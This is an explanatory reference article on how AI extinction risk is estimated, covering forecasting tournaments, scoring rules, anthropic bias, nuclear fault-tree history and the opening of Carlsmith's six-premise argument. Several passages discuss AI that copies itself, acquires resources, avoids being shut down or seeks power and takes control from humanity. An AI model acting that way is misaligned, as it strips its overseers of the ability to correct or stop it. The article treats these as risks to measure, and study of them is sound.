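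Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections or the weather. He adds that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world. Even the 50% depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Extinction gets a half if the options are extinction and survival, weighted equally, but a third if survival is split into survival with people in charge and survival with AI in charge.

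Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They say they object to the quality of these particular estimates and to their use in policy. Alexander shows that Hubinger may reasonably report his belief as a number, but whether anyone else should adopt that number depends on Hubinger's reasons for it.

### The number implied by a decision

A decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government turns down a $10 billion programme that would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If it decides by comparing expected costs, it is acting as though the catastrophe had a probability below 1 in 10,000 ($10 billion divided by $100 trillion). As *Big Bang, Low Bar* puts it, doing nothing is one of the options, so people who have to choose must use whatever rough estimates they have.

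*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends another way to choose, which is to propose several courses of action, criticise each one and pick whichever survives best, with more rounds of criticism for more important decisions. If a government rejected the $10 billion programme because it would not work, or because it would give one agency too much power, nobody could work out from the refusal how likely the government thought the catastrophe was. A decision implies a probability only if whoever makes it weighs costs against probabilities. But critics of a plan will often say that it guards against something too unlikely to matter, and then they need some idea of how likely the event is.

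Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense for a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a judgement about the probability of extinction.

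### Nobody survives to record it

The absence of any past extinction is weak evidence of safety, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it. Floods and frauds do not pose this problem, since they leave survivors who can record them. Suppose scientists on each of 1,000 inhabited planets run an experiment with a 99% chance of destroying their planet. Historians on the roughly ten surviving planets could truthfully write that no experiment has ever destroyed their world. Historians on 1,000 planets where the experiment is harmless would write the same thing.

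Some philosophers reply that being alive is evidence of living on a safe planet, since safe planets with historians outnumber dangerous ones with historians by a hundred to one. Others deny that people can use their own existence as evidence in this way.

This problem affected a safety report on a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, which some people feared might destroy the Earth (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without having destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be there to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form,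 and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

For AI, this mainly weakens broad reassurances, such as Alexander's observation that the world has gone eons without being destroyed. It matters less for existential catastrophes that leave people alive. People living under a permanent worldwide dictatorship would know about it, so the lack of one so far is ordinary evidence about how likely one is.

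People also survive near misses and can record them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of asteroids of a certain size, with a 0.4% chance that one strikes in any year. There is a 67% chance that none will strike in a century, so an analyst with a hundred years of records might underestimate the danger. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate.

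### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues identify a further problem with very small probabilities. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and arguments sometimes contain mistakes. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound, and let P(X | A) be the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Then:

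P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

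The chance of an error in a risk estimate can be much greater than the estimated risk, because people make serious mistakes even when they have every reason to be careful. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman. One study of the Brookhaven collider put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, where a physicist had spoken of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure vastly smaller than the chance that it is wrong.

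Using several independent arguments can reduce the problem. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Physicists took a similar approach to the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

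In the debate about AI, the formula shows why people who are nearly certain should allow for errors in their arguments. Suppose a sceptic argues that superintelligence is impossible, so the risk from it is zero. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 2% in that case, the sceptic's estimate should be 0.1%. Now suppose a pessimist has an argument that makes extinction 99% likely. If that argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be only 5%, the pessimist's estimate should be about 80%.

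Ord and colleagues think that correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong hardly matters for moderately high estimates, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true only when the argument is very probably sound, which is hard to claim for arguments about superintelligence. If an argument for 10% has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the corrected estimate is 5.5%.

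All these corrections depend on two numbers that nobody can measure. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of the probability of disaster if a safety argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as support for their view. They argue that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong, so anyone who allows for that chance has to guess. The formula gives good reason to distrust a risk estimate of one in a billion, but it cannot provide a reliable one.

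### Comparing the methods

Even if every estimate involves some guesswork, the method still matters. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from volcanoes to AI, and rated ten methods used to make such claims. They judged each method on how rigorously it uses the evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily small research groups can use it, and how useful its results are.

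| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
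| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving some experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal judgements, and Beard and colleagues say the best method depends on the purpose. The philosophical arguments at the top of the table include the "doomsday argument", which assumes that people alive today are at a typical point in human history and uses this to estimate how long humanity will last. Such arguments use no evidence about particular dangers, but they can provide a starting belief to revise.

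Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion. But estimates can disagree even when they are based on data and a clear model. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic, multiplying the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would spread outside. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Anyone who rejects AI estimates because they vary by a factor of 100 has at least as much reason to reject some pandemic estimates.

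Beard and colleagues particularly want more structured discussion among experts. In one case, the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people. Many denied that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then had them consider what such a disease would have to be like. Most then gave useful answers that broadly agreed. One still thought it impossible, but now argued that public health services would always stop the disease in time, which gave others a reason they could examine rather than a bare denial.

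Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the review in 2020. He summarises his paper in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. His first criticism is that many of the studies estimate the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, without estimating whether it would be bad enough to count as existential:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm passes the threshold | event)

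If the chance of nuclear war this century were 20%, and such a war had a 1 in 50 chance of permanently ending civilisation, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.4%. A study that estimated only the chance of war would leave out the second probability, which depends on what survivors could do.

Baum also notes that the methods with the best results in the table tend to be the hardest to use, and he concludes that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis. He doubts that calculating a number is always worth the effort. A measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the figure. Harford gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes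 or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast of total demand would not have helped the company decide what to build.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that better methods are generally harder to use, but argued that researchers could easily make their estimates both more rigorous and more accessible. Their original review has some suggestions that take little effort. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and anyone can publish a range and the reasoning behind it. The United Nations' climate panel uses separate terms for how likely something is and how confident its scientists are in that judgement, which would capture the difference between Alexander's two coins. Beard and colleagues think that existential risk researchers often skip these steps to protect their reputations, since admitting uncertainty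 can make them look less credible and explaining their reasoning lets other people find mistakes in it.

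## Expert forecasts and how far they can be checked

Beard and colleagues wanted more structured discussion among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, ran a very large exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most elaborate and well-executed attempt to forecast existential risk, but they do not trust the results.

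### The 2022 tournament

Of the tournament's 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about things like foreign elections and the price of gold. The other 80 were experts, about 30 of them in AI and the rest in subjects such as nuclear war and disease.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

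The organisers counted AI as having caused extinction if it reduced the world's population to below 5,000. This definition includes cases with a few thousand survivors, which RAND thinks might be enough for the species to recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the lower and upper quartiles of each group's estimates for 2100. A quarter of each group gave an estimate at or below the lower figure, and a quarter gave one at or above the upper figure.

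| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert gave a probability of extinction about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, but at least a quarter of the AI experts thought extinction less likely than the median superforecaster did.

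Both groups gave much lower figures for earlier dates. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert put the risk at 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is over three times the median AI expert's 2022 figure for the rest of the century.

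Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids by 2100, about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything, and notes that forecasters had historical data for this question.

The organisers hoped that months of argument would lead the two groups to agree. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, and reports that it failed. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

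Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after a long period in which little seems wrong.

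### Why the two groups disagree

Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them while answering dozens of other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

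The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.1% for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 worried participants, all experts, began with a median of 25%. By the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants who had changed their estimates gave reasons other than the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

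These figures cover extinction and a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They leave out other existential risks, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Suppose a worried participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that some encouraging event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the participant will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, have to average out at the original one:

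0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would have led the sceptics to raise their estimate from about 0.1% to about 1%. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. The researchers expected that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

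Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of them and the worried group 40%.

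The groups also had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out other large mammals. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Someone's estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect how fragile they think civilisation is.

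In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One reader of the paper thought the group had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is good reason to make them.

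### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback and have few good substitutes for the long-term outcome. The tournament therefore included questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

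Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three sets of test questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

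The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly, so their AI results are not enough to show that their higher extinction estimates deserve more trust.

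Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, superforecasters' estimates do, because trained forecasters usually outperform specialists. These results do not support ranking superforecasters above experts.

Individual participants in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple computer rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the latest trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

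The institute found practically no relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not reliably give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate. With only 38 results, the institute could have missed a modest relationship, and more questions will have answers in 2030. For now, the participants' records give almost no help in deciding whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

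Even a correct forecast of AI progress might leave much of the disagreement about extinction risk unresolved. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour, arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so the superforecasters' expectation of slower AI progress explains only part of the difference.

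### Surveys and panels since the tournament

Surveys reach more people than tournaments but usually require less work from each participant. Critics fault AI Impacts' well-known survey of AI researchers for non-response bias, meaning that the people who reply may differ from those who don't. For example, if 200 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about extinction, and half of them reply but a tenth of the others do, the survey receives 100 replies from worried researchers and 80 from the others. More than half of the replies then come from worried researchers, although they are only a fifth of the field.

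Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore surveys that only collect and average numbers. They prefer exercises in which forecasters explain their reasons, as in the tournament. A later Delphi study, Noetel's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gathered the judgements of 272 experts on many kinds of AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before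 the survey closed.

Superforecasters now largely agree with experts about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected it in 2060 and experts in 2046. In 2026, under a different definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The 2026 forecasts were of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so people had to predict each other's opinions. An earlier question of this kind led to an error that the institute corrected in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

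Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for a catastrophe of the same size. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, but expert estimates have not obviously jumped despite the surprising progress since 2022.

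Superforecasters consider some dangers from AI likely. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2031, so the panel can partly check this forecast fairly soon.

Forecasts can also be tied to test results. In a memo on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models achieved certain results in tests. It also found that the experts underestimated what existing models could do. Laboratories can check whether a model passes such a test, but not whether passing it makes an epidemic five times as likely.

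### How to score a probability

A single outcome can't settle whether a forecaster was right to give an event a 70% chance, so researchers judge a long series of forecasts. They use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect their best score if they state their true belief. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

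If someone believes there is a 70% chance of rain and says so, their expected score is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25, so the forecaster does better by reporting what they believe.

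The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. For the Mathematical Olympiad result, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a score of ln(0.023), or about −3.8, and the experts' 8.6% gives about −2.5. A forecaster who had given the result a probability of zero would have scored minus infinity, which no later scores could offset.

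Overestimating a rare event lowers a forecaster's score very little by comparison. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores about −0.01 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost zero. A forecaster who does well on ordinary questions can therefore exaggerate many small risks and still have an excellent record.

### Can a track record expose exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor base an argument on this difference. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The first is the better forecaster, but it might take a very long time to see this in their records.

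The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%. On those questions, the first forecaster's expected log score is better by something on the order of 0.01, so the average advantage over all questions is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Luck causes much larger differences, because the scores have a variance of about 0.1 per question. Over *N* questions, the random error in the comparison is roughly √(0.1/*N*). With 100 million questions, this error falls to about 0.00003, a third of the advantage, and the better forecaster will usually be ahead.

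The average advantage in Brier score is only about 0.000001, and reducing the random error to about a third of that takes on the order of a trillion questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events.

Their numbers depend on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. One might get many unpredictable events and the other many easy ones. If both answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them and receive identical scores on those, so most of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared.

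The following rough calculation is this reference's own, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. For an event with a true probability *p* below 1%, the honest forecaster's expected advantage in log score is:

*p* × ln(*p*/0.01) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/0.99)

If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, this averages about 0.0025. The variance of the difference between the two scores is also about 0.0025. For a 95% chance that the honest forecaster is ahead after *n* of these questions, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times its random error:

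0.0025 = 1.645 × √(0.0025/*n*)

*n* = 1.645²/0.0025 ≈ 1,100

In the original example, only one question in 100 falls below 1%, so a mixed set would need about 110,000 questions, which is still a lot but about a thousandth of 100 million. With the Brier score, the same approach would require about 80,000 questions instead of a trillion.

If 1,100 rare events have an average true probability of 0.5%, about five or six of them should happen. A cautious forecaster who gives each one a 1% chance would expect 11. That difference would usually be noticeable, so 1,100 events can be enough to show that the forecasts are too high.

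In principle, researchers can detect this kind of exaggeration by asking every forecaster about the same long list of unlikely events, such as whether each of 1,100 sound banks will fail this year. The tournament had only 172 questions, many of them not about rare events, so its results cannot be used to test for it. Smaller risks would require a longer list. To detect exaggeration by someone who never gives a probability below 0.01%, researchers would need about 110,000 questions whose true probabilities were all below 0.01%.

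But a good score on predicting bank failures would not show that someone can estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that skill at predicting elections would not make a forecast of an alien landing credible. No set of resolved questions resembles AI extinction closely enough to show who is good at predicting it. In this form, their objection holds. It is the reference class problem again, applied to forecasters instead of events. A long record on rare events could still show that a person habitually exaggerates or dismisses small risks, which would be a reason to trust their estimate for AI less.

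Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones such as test results or effects on the economy, because people can check them. They warn that the wording of the question matters a great deal. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too weak to matter much for policy.

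### Biases in both directions

If past scores cannot be used to tell whose estimate is best, how people become forecasters matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor think selection raises estimates. People often enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and those who believe this have more reason to fear it. They then spend their careers among colleagues who agree. In parts of the AI safety community, giving a high estimate has also become a way to show commitment.

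Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters because many belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the tournament report quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Selection may therefore have raised the experts' estimates, but it explains the superforecasters' estimates less well. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

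Superforecasters may be biased in the other direction. They earned their reputation on questions that usually had answers within a year or two, and most things change little in that time. Someone who habitually expects little change can score well for years and still miss a rare upheaval. Superforecasters' low forecasts for AI progress fit this pattern, although underestimating the speed of progress does not necessarily mean they also underestimate the risk of extinction.

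Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They leave these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the high estimates behind the policy. Their argument is about who should carry the burden of proof, and it gives no reason to think that the errors in the estimates are all in the same direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to give high estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but under a proper scoring rule the forecaster expects the best score from reporting the average, about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by a belief. For a decision about a single event, though, the average is the correct probability, because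 the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%. Reporting the average is a mistake only if the forecaster had no good reason to think 10% was that likely.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's forecasts. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A reader of the announcement attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or usually sees in that format. People mostly use percentages for fairly likely events and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning the lottery. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected because they had firmer opinions or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but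 even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's could change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how best to elicit very low probabilities. Most research on forecasting concerns events with a chance of between 20% and 80%. Readers can also misinterpret the estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view of AI as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimistic.

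The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring to encourage careful long-term forecasts. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to score the forecasts against the outcome, participants earned higher scores by correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. In an earlier test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those produced under ordinary scoring. It works best if careful thought leads people towards the truth and they have no easier way to guess each other's answers.

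Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for extinction. Thinking harder may not help when there is so little evidence, and the tournament's published medians now give everyone an easy guess. If future participants all start from 3% and 0.38%, their estimates could converge without becoming more accurate.

In 2022, the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar reports a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100 among the top fifth of superforecasters, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Karger and colleagues found that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried the other participants were, which may be a sign of poorer judgement in general. But superforecasters were better than experts at predicting others' answers only because they were better at predicting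 other superforecasters, a small group who had spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

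## Splitting an existential scenario into steps

Participants in the 2022 tournament had to give a single estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction. Engineers who study a disaster that has never happened usually split it into smaller events, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. American nuclear engineers did this in the 1970s for a reactor meltdown.

### Fault trees and event trees

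An engineer draws a fault tree by starting with the accident and working backwards to its possible causes. For an event tree, the engineer starts with a first mishap, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through everything that might stop it from getting worse.

In an invented example, a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, and either one is enough. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. Pumping fails only if both pumps fail, so the engineer joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Both pumps also need electricity, and the supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Losing both pumps or the electricity supply stops the cooling, so the engineer joins these two problems with an OR gate. For small probabilities, this means adding them: 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

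That result goes into the event tree. Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the building around the reactor leaks in one meltdown out of ten. The yearly chance of a radioactive leak is then:

0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.00000011, or about 1 in 9 million

An engineer can do this calculation even if nobody has seen such a leak, but needs failure rates for the parts and a full list of the ways they can fail. It is easy to leave something off that list, such as a defect shared by both pumps. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that both have the same manufacturing defect, the chance that both fail is about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a defect of this kind once disabled the emergency shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

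### The Reactor Safety Study

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how widely earlier estimates of the risk of a major reactor accident had varied. In the 1960s, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that there could be one such accident in every 500 years of operation. Another estimate for the commission ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000.

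In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with fault trees. Stephen Hanauer, one of its advisers, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Nearly 60 experts worked on the Reactor Safety Study, which came out in October 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator by then, announced that someone living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

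Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It did conclude that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margin of error, according to the policy statement that the NRC's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The team had too little data in many cases, could not put numbers on common-cause failures and had used some questionable statistics. Lewis agreed in a television interview that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report). *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* is more favourable, arguing that the team understated the risk by a factor of less than four, if at all, and more likely overstated it.

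In January 1979 the NRC said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Its staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's team had identified small cooling water leaks and operator mistakes as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both played a part at Three Mile Island. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC considered it important for licensing, new designs and research priorities.

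The accident supported the team's account of how a meltdown could begin, but one accident could not show whether their probabilities were right. This suggests that a tree can help analysts find weak points in an AI scenario before anyone can trust the probability it produces. Rasmussen's team lacked a record of meltdowns, but they had some data on valves, pumps and power supplies. The probability would be much harder to estimate for a scenario where AI takes control from humanity, because most of the steps are as unprecedented as the outcome.

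### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits one such scenario into six premises. Carlsmith wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. In the scenario, people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

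The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand how having power over people would help them do so. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
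|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power than ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
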